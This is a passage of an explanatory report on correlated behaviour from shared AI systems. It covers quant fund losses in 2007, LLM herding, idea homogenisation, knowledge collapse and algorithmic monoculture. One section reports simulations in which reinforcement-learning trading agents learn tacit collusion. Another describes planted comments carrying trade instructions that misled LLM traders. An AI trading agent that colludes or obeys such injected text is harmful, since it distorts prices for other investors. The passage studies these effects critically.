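| Chance of a 10% fall | 1 in 10 billion | 10% | 7% |

In a real market, other investors would probably start buying before the price had fallen that far. But something like what the last column shows seems to have happened to a group of computer-driven funds in August 2007.

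### The losses of August 2007

These funds used statistical models to trade hundreds or thousands of stocks at a time. Many were market-neutral, meaning they bought some stocks and bet against others of equal total value, so that gains and losses from a general market move would roughly cancel out. In the week of August 6, some of the most consistently profitable funds suffered unprecedented losses. Press reports the following week put losses for the month so far at 5% to 30%.

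Funds keep their holdings secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day it bought stocks that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better, expecting part of the difference to reverse. They also simulated a version with 8:1 leverage, where the bets for and against stocks total eight times the fund's own capital.

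| | Aug 7 | Aug 8 | Aug 9 | Aug 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated strategy, basic version | −1.2% | −2.8% | −2.9% | +5.9% |
| Simulated strategy, 8:1 leverage | −4.6% | −11.3% | −11.4% | +23.7% |
| S&P 500 stock index | +0.6% | +1.4% | −3.0% | 0.0% |

A fund that started Tuesday with $100 and followed the leveraged strategy would have had about $75 by Thursday evening. It would have recovered to about $93 on Friday if it kept its positions, but stayed at about $75 if it sold everything on Thursday to stop the losses.

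Khandani and Lo infer that at least one large fund sold its portfolio in a hurry, perhaps because it needed cash to cover losses on mortgage investments. Those sales moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. Some of these funds then cut their positions, by choice or because they had exceeded their lenders' limits, and these cuts caused more losses. The rebound supports this account, because prices would probably have stayed down if the stocks had really become less valuable.

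The funds could end up with similar holdings without copying one another, because they had searched the same historical data and found the same patterns, and many used standard risk models from the same few vendors. Their models also seem to have badly underestimated the danger. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs said the bank was seeing 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. In the ten-fund example, a firm that wrongly assumed the signals were independent would consider a 10% fall a 9.5-standard-deviation event, although it would happen on one day in ten.

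The simulated strategy's average daily return, before trading costs, fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, partly because markets were calmer and partly because so much money had moved into similar strategies. Many managers seem to have responded by borrowing more instead of switching to other strategies, which made their funds riskier. To match the strategy's 1998 return in 2007, a fund would have needed leverage of almost 9:1, up from 2:1.

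The same strategy was almost unharmed in August 1998, even when Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was heading for collapse. Khandani and Lo suggest that by 2007 there was more money in these strategies, more borrowing, and more firms that traded both stocks and debt, so trouble in one market could spread to another.

They call their explanation tentative because it relies on indirect evidence. In a 2011 follow-up, also titled *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, they looked for direct evidence of the selling in transaction data. Their simulations point to a 45-minute burst of selling on August 1 and a longer one on the morning of August 6. They also suggest that, starting on August 8, firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell withdrew some of their money, which left fewer buyers to absorb the sales.

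The events of 2007 are the best real-world evidence that similar trading programs can lose money together. But those programs were much simpler than today's AI, so this precedent can't show whether programs that learn for themselves make such losses more or less likely.

### Programs that learn not to compete

Trading programs can also become alike in a way that makes prices move too little. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which a few speculators know what an asset will be worth at the end of each trading period. If the asset is underpriced, they all want to buy. But large orders push the price toward the asset's true value, which leaves less profit for each of them. The speculators would earn more as a group if they all placed small orders, as members of a cartel would, but each could gain in the short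 run by placing a larger one.

The researchers let programs play the speculators. Each used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a table of how much it expects to earn from each order size in each situation. A situation here consists of the asset's current value and the previous period's price and value. After each trade, the program updates one entry in the table:

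$$
Q(s,x) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,x) + \alpha\left[\pi + \rho \max_{x'} Q(s',x')\right]
$$

Here *s* is the situation, *x* is the order, π is the profit it earned and *s′* is the situation that followed. ρ sets how much future profits count, and α sets how much weight the latest result gets. The program usually places the order with the highest estimate but occasionally tries a random one. It does this less often as training goes on.

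The programs couldn't communicate or identify whom they were trading against. In a wide range of simulated markets, they still learned to place cautious orders and earned more than they would have under competition. They reached this outcome in two different ways, depending on the market.

Prices revealed a lot about what the speculators had done in markets with little random trading by others and many investors who didn't react to news. If the price had responded only moderately to the asset's value in the previous period, the programs traded cautiously. If it had responded strongly, a sign that someone had placed large orders, they all traded aggressively for a while. This works like a punishment, because a program that places large orders gains once and then faces tougher competition. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, and people can use it too.

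In noisier markets, the programs couldn't detect such patterns, but they still came to favor cautious orders because they stopped using aggressive ones too early. Suppose an aggressive order earns 5 on average and a cautious one earns 4, α is 0.3, and the program ignores future profits. If one aggressive order happens to lose 15, its estimate drops from 5 to −1. The program switches to cautious orders and rarely tries an aggressive one again, so the low estimate is rarely corrected. If the order happens to earn 25 instead, the estimate rises to 11, but the program keeps using aggressive orders and later results bring the estimate back down. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, which favors cautious orders because their profits depend less on luck.

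Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity." Both made it harder to trade without moving the price and made prices less accurate. But a drop in random trading strengthens the first and weakens the second, so a reform that made prices more informative could discourage one kind of collusion and encourage the other.

All the programs in these simulations used the same algorithm with the same settings. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues write that using the same algorithm helps the programs collude but isn't necessary. They also argue that a speculator would have little reason to switch to a better algorithm, since rivals would upgrade too and everyone's profits would shrink. The second argument is less convincing, because a firm might earn a lot before its rivals caught up.

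Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the abstract by Dou and colleagues says there was no agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by its results: the speculators earn more than they would under competition, although each could gain in the short run by trading more aggressively. The definition matters in court because antitrust enforcers look for communication or shared intent, but it doesn't affect the finding that prices became less accurate. A more important question is whether this happens outside simulations, and Dou and colleagues describe their experiments as a proof of concept. Both kinds of collusion also weakened when there were more speculators, so collusion is probably less of a danger in markets with many well-informed traders.

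### Do language models follow the crowd?

Traders increasingly use large language models, which can read news and company reports as well as prices. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether these models herd, which they define as ignoring your own information to do what most earlier traders did.

Hansen and Lee repeated a 2009 experiment in which 32 finance professionals in London traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader could see the earlier trades and got a private signal that was right 70% of the time. The price started at 50 and changed as people bought and sold. Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four language models and averaged the results.

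In the first version of the experiment, following the private signal was always best. The models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In the second version, the price reacted less to each trade, so following the crowd was sometimes more profitable. The models followed their private signals 97% of the time, and the professionals 51%.

The models never herded in either version, and the professionals herded in only about 5 to 6% of their decisions, so the difference in herding is small. Most of the gap comes from other things the professionals did more often, such as not trading.

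Part of the reason is that the models tended to ignore what they could have learned from other traders. In one case, the earlier trades included four purchases and one sale, and the price was about 62. A model reasoned that a bad signal made the asset worth 30, so it would sell. Given the earlier purchases, the asset's expected value was about 83, even with the bad signal. Hansen and Lee also tried telling the models when herding was profitable. The models then herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to about 15 units of play money. A firm that tuned its models for profit might therefore bring herding back.

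When a red signal meant good news and a green one meant bad news, one of the four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, traded the wrong way every time. If many firms had used that model, they would all have made the same mistake at once, even without herding. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not have this problem. All four models are now well behind the best available.

In a 2026 presentation of the study, Hansen and Lee suggest that AI's reliance on private information could make markets react in more varied ways. That depends on whether the information is really private. Each signal in the experiment was drawn separately, but in a real market, two models that read the same news report may place the same trade without reacting to each other.

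### When every model reads the same news

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its value, recent price trends, and analysts' views. A sensible trader should respond to the gap, so they subtracted that response from each model's trades and measured how closely the remaining choices agreed. The higher the models scored on general tests, the more these choices agreed. Because of this overlap, averaging the choices of any number of models would remove only about half of the variance.

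Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. That is weak evidence that changing suppliers wouldn't help, because only about three of the 21 pairs came from the same company. The link with capability is stronger, but the pairs are all drawn from the same seven models, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent pairs would.

Ross and colleagues then built a market in which the value of an asset jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They mixed copies of one language model with traders who bought and sold at random. The larger the share of language models, the more closely the price followed the value, because the models' valuations were similar and correct.

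Next, the researchers added eight comments to what every model read in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high. The models then sold when they should have bought. When they made up the whole market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's trades moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100% under ordinary mixed commentary.

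This is the ten-fund example with a false news story as the shared signal. The experiment shows that shared misinformation can lead otherwise accurate traders to destabilize a market. However, the comments contained instructions to trade on the lower value, and the random traders couldn't read them. People might have made the same mistake after reading eight unanimous comments, so the experiment doesn't show that models are easier to fool than people.

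Other experiments find that models' judgments overlap. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), one study found that eight language models' stock-price predictions tend to move together. Another found that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. This figure resembles the effective numbers in the first section, but it counts independent opinions instead of strategies.

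In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, however, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) found that different model families traded quite differently in a double auction, where buyers and sellers post offers until they find a price that both accept. Markets of language models also reached the equilibrium price more slowly than markets of people, or not at all. Ross and colleagues had shown their models an estimate of the asset's value, whereas traders in these auctions typically know only what the item is worth to them. Models may agree more when the prompt gives them a number to trade toward.

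### What happens with real money?

Some language models already trade with real money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports on two groups of agents from a company's own trading systems. One group traded speculative cryptocurrencies for 21 days through 3,505 user-funded accounts. The researchers also replayed 416 recorded situations with several leading models. They couldn't detect a difference in the quality of the models' decisions, but some model families made much more stable choices than others. If the models are about equally good, traders could spread out across them with little loss in decision quality. But equally good models can still make the same mistakes, and results from speculative cryptocurrencies may not apply to the stock market.

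Researchers could test whether such agents move together using a standard herding measure from Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny. It compares the share of investors buying a particular stock with the share buying across all stocks. If half of all trades are purchases but 80% of the funds trading one stock are buying it, those funds are probably moving together. Unlike Hansen and Lee's definition, this measure includes similar trading that results from shared information as well as from copying.

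*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on language-model traders, found no study that applied this measure or a similar one to live trading by agents. The evidence that modern AI traders act alike therefore comes from laboratory tests and simulated markets.

### What regulators can and can't see

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, discusses AI-related market correlations in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). According to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the board said that regulators were still at an early stage in tracking the risks of AI in finance, and that market correlations were among the hardest to monitor because there is too little data and transparency. In a presentation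 a month later, Oezcan (2025), a member of the board's secretariat, said the growing use of AI in finance was "not yet transformational" but could amplify existing weaknesses, many of which existing rules already address.

Hansen and Lee's presentation includes similar warnings from two other institutions. It cites a 2025 Bank of England report for the concern that market concentration could lead AI traders to act alike, and a 2024 International Monetary Fund (IMF) report in which herding is among the most frequently cited risks of generative AI in capital markets. These warnings are reasons to collect data, but they don't show that AI has already made markets move together. How often people mention a risk is also a poor guide to its size.

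The Financial Stability Board recommends that authorities track AI use with direct and indirect indicators. Its case study covers financial firms' reliance on a few outside suppliers, including how concentrated these suppliers are and how easily firms could replace them. This information helps in judging what would happen if a supplier's service failed, but it is a poorer guide to whether firms will trade alike, because two firms can use the same model with different data and instructions, or different models that process the same news.

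To measure the problem directly, regulators would need to know which model a firm used for each decision, what information the model received and what the firm then traded. They would also need to link these records across firms. They could then check whether firms that use the same model change how they trade at the same time when its developer updates it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* notes that most existing studies record what agents do within one firm or a simulation, and that none records coordination between firms in a live market.

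Researchers had a similar problem in 2007. Khandani and Lo wrote that some people in the industry knew what had happened but weren't free to disclose it.

Several remedies could be tried before better data is available. Ross and colleagues suggest testing models in groups for correlated behavior, as well as individually, and requiring firms to disclose which models they use. They also ask whether developers could train models to behave differently from one another without making them worse. But each firm wants the most capable model, even if the market would be safer with a mixture of models.

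Hansen and Lee expect measures such as circuit breakers, which pause trading after a large price move, to help more against panic than against selling that makes sense for each firm. A pause gives other investors time to notice a bargain. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reports that none of the academic trading systems it rated has the controls that market rules require.

Regulators and lenders could also consider looser risk limits. In the ten-fund example, raising the shared limit from 3% to 5% would cut the chance of a 10% fall from 7% to about 0.2%. But each fund would have to accept larger losses before selling, and its lenders might not agree. Khandani and Lo call the funds' decision to cut risk in August 2007 "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous."

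## Do people's ideas grow alike when they think with the same models?

Language models can make short stories, essays and research questions more alike, because a model tends to give similar answers to everyone who asks the same question, even if hundreds of other answers would do as well. Nobody has a score for this kind of work like the chance of winning that a Go program uses to rank moves, or the expected profit that a trading program uses to rank trades. Some of the variety lost in Go corners probably consisted of mistakes, but writing doesn't improve when people stop using one of two equally good metaphors.

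Epistemic diversity is variety in the beliefs, methods, questions and sources a community draws on. Researchers can't measure all of that at once, so they usually collect many answers to the same task and measure how much the answers differ. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. The similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 for near copies and close to 0 for unrelated answers.

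### Better stories that resemble each other

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third worked alone, 100 could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence starting idea, and 98 could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

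Access to one idea raised stories' ratings by 5.4% for novelty and 3.7% for usefulness. Access to five ideas raised them by 8.1% for novelty and 9.0% for usefulness. The usefulness rating included how publishable the story was. Writers who had done poorly on a separate creativity test gained the most and caught up with those who had done well, whose ratings hardly changed.

The stories also became more alike. On a 0-to-100 scale, a story's similarity to the rest of its group rose by 0.87 points with one idea from the model and 0.72 with five. The scores of stories written without the model spanned only 8.1 points, so each increase was about a tenth of that range. Writers also stayed fairly close to the model's suggestions. This is another case of novelty rising while diversity falls, which is possible because readers judged each story's novelty separately.

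Other experiments find a loss of diversity more consistently than a gain in novelty. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies in which each human essay added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as a GPT-4 essay did. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), which pools earlier experiments, also finds that ideas are less diverse with AI, but that the effect on creativity varies a lot between studies. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) describes a crowdsourcing contest in which people working alone proposed solutions that were more novel than those of people working with AI, but scored lower on feasibility and value.

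### Do different models give different answers?

If models differed enough, people could keep their ideas varied by using different ones. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, 50 times per request, with settings that allow a lot of randomness. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river, and a smaller group of answers compared it to a weaver.

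Whether 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared it with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a subject and some vocabulary, whoever writes them. In the current version of the paper, they acknowledge that this comparison is not a matched baseline.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reexamines pairs of the original answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of the original tests. So the models did repeat ideas, but the original comparison made the repetition look much larger than it was.

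Schaeffer and colleagues also counted the metaphors in 750 answers from 15 newer models, and the river appeared in 80.5% of them. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor rather than a list, the effective number of metaphors (Shannon diversity) was only 1.86. They dispute the claim that answers form two clusters, since the weaver was just one of many minor alternatives, but their count still shows severe concentration. Time was an extreme example, though, as it was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

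People may also favor the river as a metaphor for time, which dates back to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### Comparing models with people

Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, had a human baseline. They used 87 short stories from an online writing forum, 3,047 suggestions from 109 people for unusual uses of everyday objects, and 659 smartphone slogans from 95 people. They then gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the same tasks, with 50 runs for each story prompt, object or slogan request. If κ is the average similarity of two answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, the diversity of a model relative to people is

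$$
\rho = \frac{1 - \kappa_{\text{model}}}{1 - \kappa_{\text{human}}}
$$

A value of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's. All nine combinations of model and task fell below 1. GPT-5.4's slogans had the lowest value, 0.18.

When Azad and Baten counted only whether two answers named the same use for an object, the ratios were much higher, at 0.72 to 0.94. But these figures can make the loss look too small. If two people name the same use 5% of the time, a ratio of 0.94 would mean that two of the model's answers match 11% of the time, and the effective number of uses (the inverse Simpson index) would drop from 20 to about 9. At a ratio of 0.72, it would drop to about 3.

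The comparison also puts the models at a slight disadvantage, because they got identical instructions every time, while each person brings a different background to the task. Real users often add their own details to prompts. When Azad and Baten told the models to answer as people with different personalities, diversity rose in eight of the nine combinations, and the diversity of GPT-5.4's slogans rose from 0.18 to about 0.93.

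Rewording the request also increases variety, though perhaps less than it seems. In tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, asking for startling imagery or for something other than the obvious metaphor cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 34%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, so some of the measured variety may be old ideas in new wording.

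Writers have a reason to make this effort if they benefit from being distinctive. Azad and Baten model this as a crowding problem, like the one chess players face with popular openings. In their model, once ten other people use the same source, AI has to save enough time or raise quality enough to make up for 73 to 96% of the value of being distinctive. Whether this restores variety depends on whether people notice the overlap. The writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment never saw each other's stories and earned nothing extra for standing out.

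### Who has the idea and who writes it down

The effect also depends on how people divide the work with a model. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) compared several arrangements on two kinds of task. Participants either wrote very short stories from three given words or proposed scientific hypotheses, for example about why the stars might be disappearing one by one. The researchers collected 50 pieces of work for each task and arrangement.

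In simulations, diversity fell most when people copied the model's answer. It fell less when the model wrote a draft for a person to edit, or a person wrote one for the model to finish. When the model only suggested ideas and people did the writing, hypotheses were more varied than those of people working alone, and stories were only slightly less varied. Replacing one model with a mixture of five models and many personas increased diversity in most arrangements.

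Nguyen and colleagues also worked out what happens as more people adopt AI. Let *x* be the share of people who use it, and measure diversity as the average difference between two randomly chosen pieces of work. Then

$$
D(x) = (1-x)^2 D_H + x^2 D_A + 2x(1-x) D_{HA}
$$

where $D_H$ is the average difference between two unaided pieces, $D_A$ between two AI-assisted ones, and $D_{HA}$ between one of each. Suppose these are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.70. Diversity starts at 0.60, rises to 0.63 when a third of people use AI, and falls to 0.50 when everyone does. The first users add a new kind of work to the mix, and later ones crowd into it.

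Several of the measured curves for mixed models had this hump, so a study of early adoption could find widening where a later one would find narrowing. But the researchers produced the curves by mixing samples from separate groups. They didn't observe people deciding whether to use AI, and people who avoid it may differ from those who use it.

### Do models pass on fewer facts and opinions than a web search?

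Sameness also matters when people use models to learn about the world. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) measured how many different claims models make about a topic. The researchers gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons or the Berlin Wall. They used software to split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims and group those that meant the same thing. They then adjusted the samples so that each covered a similar share of what the model might say, and calculated the effective number of claims per topic (Shannon diversity).

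Newer models generally made more varied claims than older ones, except in the Qwen family. GPT-5 was the most varied, with an effective number of about 2,600 claims. The top 40 Google results for the same topics reached about 3,100, at least 19% more. Models made considerably more varied claims when they could consult web pages before answering, and large models made less varied claims than small ones.

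The measure counts false claims the same as true ones, so part of the small models' advantage could come from mistakes. The comparison with Google also describes what a whole population could see, but a person who reads a single answer from a model might come away with as narrow a view as someone who opens only the first search result.

Some of the missing knowledge is local. Wright and colleagues asked their questions in English and compared the answers about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For five of the eight, the answers reflected significantly more of the variety in the English articles than in the local-language ones. A model could therefore offer many different claims about a country while leaving out much of what people there write about it.

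### Do scientists who use AI study fewer topics?

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. A language model used titles and abstracts to identify about 311,000 of them, or 0.75%, as using AI. Its labels agreed well with those of human experts.

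Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. They also led their first project 1.4 years sooner. But their papers covered less ground as a group. To measure this, Hao and colleagues turned each paper into an embedding of 768 numbers, which works like a position on a map with 768 dimensions. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others from the same field, found the center **c** of each sample, and defined its knowledge extent as the distance from there to the farthest paper:

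$$
KE = \max_i \lVert \mathbf{p}_i - \mathbf{c} \rVert
$$

After 1,000 repetitions, the median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. Their extent was smaller in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

One unusual paper can determine the extent of a sample, so this measure is a poor guide to where most papers are. Hao and colleagues therefore also calculated the entropy of the papers' distribution, which was lower for AI papers too. Part of the gap may come from the wording of titles and abstracts. Two papers that apply neural networks to different diseases share some vocabulary, which could bring them closer on the map.

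Self-selection is a bigger problem, because ambitious or well-funded scientists may take up AI sooner and would have published more anyway. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

The same problem affects the result for topics. AI needs data, and Hao and colleagues found that scientists use it disproportionately in areas with plenty of data. AI papers may cluster around similar topics because AI works only in some areas, even if no scientist gave up another topic to use it. Adding a small, narrow group of papers to a broad field doesn't narrow the field unless it draws work away from other topics. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to follow the same scientists before and after they started using AI, and compare them with similar scientists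 who never used it.

AlphaFold's predicted structures drew research toward neglected proteins, which suggests that the availability of data matters more than AI itself. AI may narrow science when it depends on existing data and widen it when it supplies data where there was little.

*Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI tend to be cited more and to score higher on two measures of novelty, including new combinations of existing knowledge. This is evidence against the idea that scientists who use AI merely repeat old work. It doesn't contradict Hao and colleagues, since papers can each be new and still cover similar ground.

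Most of the period that Hao and colleagues cover came before ChatGPT, and they describe their results for the years since 2023 as preliminary. Earlier AI programs mainly analyzed data, whereas language models can also suggest what to study, and their suggestions can be very similar. When Nguyen and colleagues asked a model why the stars were disappearing, all three sample answers they print involved dark matter. If many scientists took a model's suggestions, they could end up with similar projects even in fields with little data.

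AI may also produce more ideas than scientists can test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes checking these ideas as a new bottleneck in science. The range of science then depends increasingly on which ideas people choose to test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) predicts that scientists will avoid expensive tests of AI-generated hypotheses unless they have good reason to expect useful results. This caution is sensible for each laboratory, but it favors familiar ideas.

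### Scientific monocultures

*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) argues that AI could narrow science without scientists noticing. As AI makes some work faster and cheaper, researchers will favor questions and methods suited to AI. A psychologist who replaces volunteers with a language model, for example, can easily study how people answer surveys but not how they behave face to face. Researchers may then believe they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only those AI can help test.

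They also worry that if researchers treat a model as a neutral observer that can stand in for all scientists, science could lose the variety of problems that scientists with different backgrounds notice. James Evans, one of Hao's co-authors, similarly warns that without diverse approaches, science could settle too early on established ideas, according to the UChicago Data Science Institute's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*.

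The best counterargument is that AI also changes who can take part. A biologist can now write software without years of training in programming, and a small laboratory can get a predicted protein structure without paying for the experiment. Newcomers and people crossing over from other fields may bring questions that insiders would not ask. Some evidence fits this view. AI helped the weaker writers most in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, and it gave women in professional Go a better way to train. Papers that use AI also combine knowledge in new ways, which suggests that some scientists are crossing between fields. Hao and colleagues found that the papers citing a given AI study spread over a slightly wider area than those citing other work.

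Other findings from Hao and colleagues make the reply less convincing. Teams that used AI averaged about two junior scientists, compared with nearly three in other teams. Juniors who used AI were more likely to later lead a project, but fewer people may get to start a career in science if teams need fewer juniors. Papers citing the same AI study were 22% less likely to cite each other, so the researchers may be working on similar problems without building on one another's results.

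Adding people to a field doesn't guarantee more variety. If a thousand newcomers ask the same model what to work on, they may choose fewer topics than a hundred specialists would. The argument that newcomers add variety is strongest when they bring their own questions and use AI to answer them. Nobody has yet compared this on a large scale with letting AI suggest the questions.

Funding could narrow the range of scientific research even if AI tools themselves don't. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) reports that funders are directing resources to AI-driven research while funding for other research is under threat. Scientists who would prefer another method may therefore adopt AI to get a grant. But in Hao and colleagues' data, funding priorities were almost unrelated to which topics researchers used AI to study.

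### Could a society lose knowledge?

Two groups of theorists have asked where such changes might lead in the long run. Both call the worst case "knowledge collapse", but they define it differently.

*AI and the problem of knowledge collapse* (Peterson, 2025) describes how relying on AI could narrow the range of knowledge people use. Language models tend to give answers from the middle of what people know and believe, and leave out unusual views. If these answers are easier to get than answers people find themselves, more people will settle for them. Rare knowledge then gets less use, and later generations don't learn it. The result depends on how much easier AI is to use and on whether people recognize the value of what it omits. Someone who expects to profit from an unusual idea has a reason to keep looking for one.

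Wright and colleagues found that models offered fewer distinct claims than a web search, as Peterson assumes. But the gap shrank as models improved, and it was smaller for models that consulted web pages. The advantage of consulting web pages could disappear if models increasingly wrote them.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a loss in the amount of knowledge people share. It assumes that a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. In an example from Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), an investor needs to know how stocks and bonds work and how much risk she can afford. People usually learn both at once, and what they learn adds a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. AI can advise the investor on her own situation, so she has less reason to study, and shared knowledge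 grows more slowly.

Less studying need not make general knowledge collapse. Suppose this knowledge loses a tenth of its value each year as it goes out of date, and people's studying adds 10 units a year. The stock settles at 100. If AI halves the amount of studying, the stock settles at 50, which is worse but stable. A collapse requires a second effect, which in the model arises because each kind of knowledge is more useful when combined with the other. A smaller stock of general knowledge therefore makes studying less rewarding, so people study even less and the stock shrinks further. Acemoglu and colleagues show that general knowledge can eventually vanish if people readily cut back on studying and the AI's advice is accurate enough. More accurate AI can thus leave people worse off in the long run, even though each piece of advice is better.

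The result reverses if society gets better at collecting and sharing what people learn. In the example, if each hour of study added twice as much to the public stock, half as much studying would keep it at 100. Acemoglu and colleagues find that better sharing always improves welfare and makes collapse less likely. The Stone Center also describes a much more drastic policy, in which governments would suspend the use of AI agents until public knowledge recovered and then permanently limit their accuracy.

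*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) criticizes this remedy as politically infeasible and questions several of the model's assumptions. The result depends on how readily people cut back on learning, which nobody has measured. The model also assumes that AI can't produce general knowledge, but it already has, for example by discovering new methods for multiplying matrices. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, adds that the model treats generations as separate and the people in them as identical. In reality generations overlap, so older people can pass on what they know, and some people like learning more than others.

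There is some evidence for the first step of the argument. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. A programmer who asks a chatbot instead may get a better answer, but other programmers can't read it. The decline shows that people contribute less to one public source, but not that programmers know less or that their knowledge has become less varied.

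A related model suggests that having one AI system for everyone is part of the problem. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that learn from people's beliefs and feed a summary back to them. In the model, several local systems, each trained on a particular community or topic, improved learning in every environment considered. Replacing them with a single global system made people learn less about at least one subject. If a single system updated too quickly, no weighting of its training data could make it reliably improve learning.

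## Can everyone using the best algorithm make collective decisions worse?

Sharing one AI system can hurt a group even if nobody loses any knowledge and the system gives the best advice available. In a monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or near copies of it, while in a polyculture they rely on different algorithms or judgments. The terms come from farming, where a disease that kills one plant in a field of identical crops may kill them all. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that an algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without such a disaster.

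### Two firms and a better ranking

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or with an algorithm that anyone can buy. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the two teams of recruiters make independent mistakes. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

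Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. In the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. If that factor is 0.5 for recruiters and 0.46 for the algorithm, recruiters put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. Before a firm knows whether it will hire first, it can expect a hire worth this much on average:

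| | Rival uses recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. But if both firms use it, each gets 6.18, less than the 6.21 each would get if both kept their recruiters.

If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the second name on the shared list, who is worth 5.00 on average, while its own recruiters would have found someone worth 5.15. Each firm still does better with the algorithm overall, because when it hires first it gets a candidate worth 7.36 instead of 7.14, and this gain outweighs the loss. The firm also has no reason to care that a more accurate first choice leaves its rival with a weaker pool.

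To show why less accurate recruiters make a better second choice, Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a hiring committee with two jobs to fill. The committee ranks the candidates and hires the top one. It can then hire the runner-up, or meet again the next day, rank everyone afresh and hire the best remaining candidate. In the ranking models they study, meeting again is better on average because it gives the committee another chance to spot someone it underrated, even though the new ranking is no more accurate than the old one.

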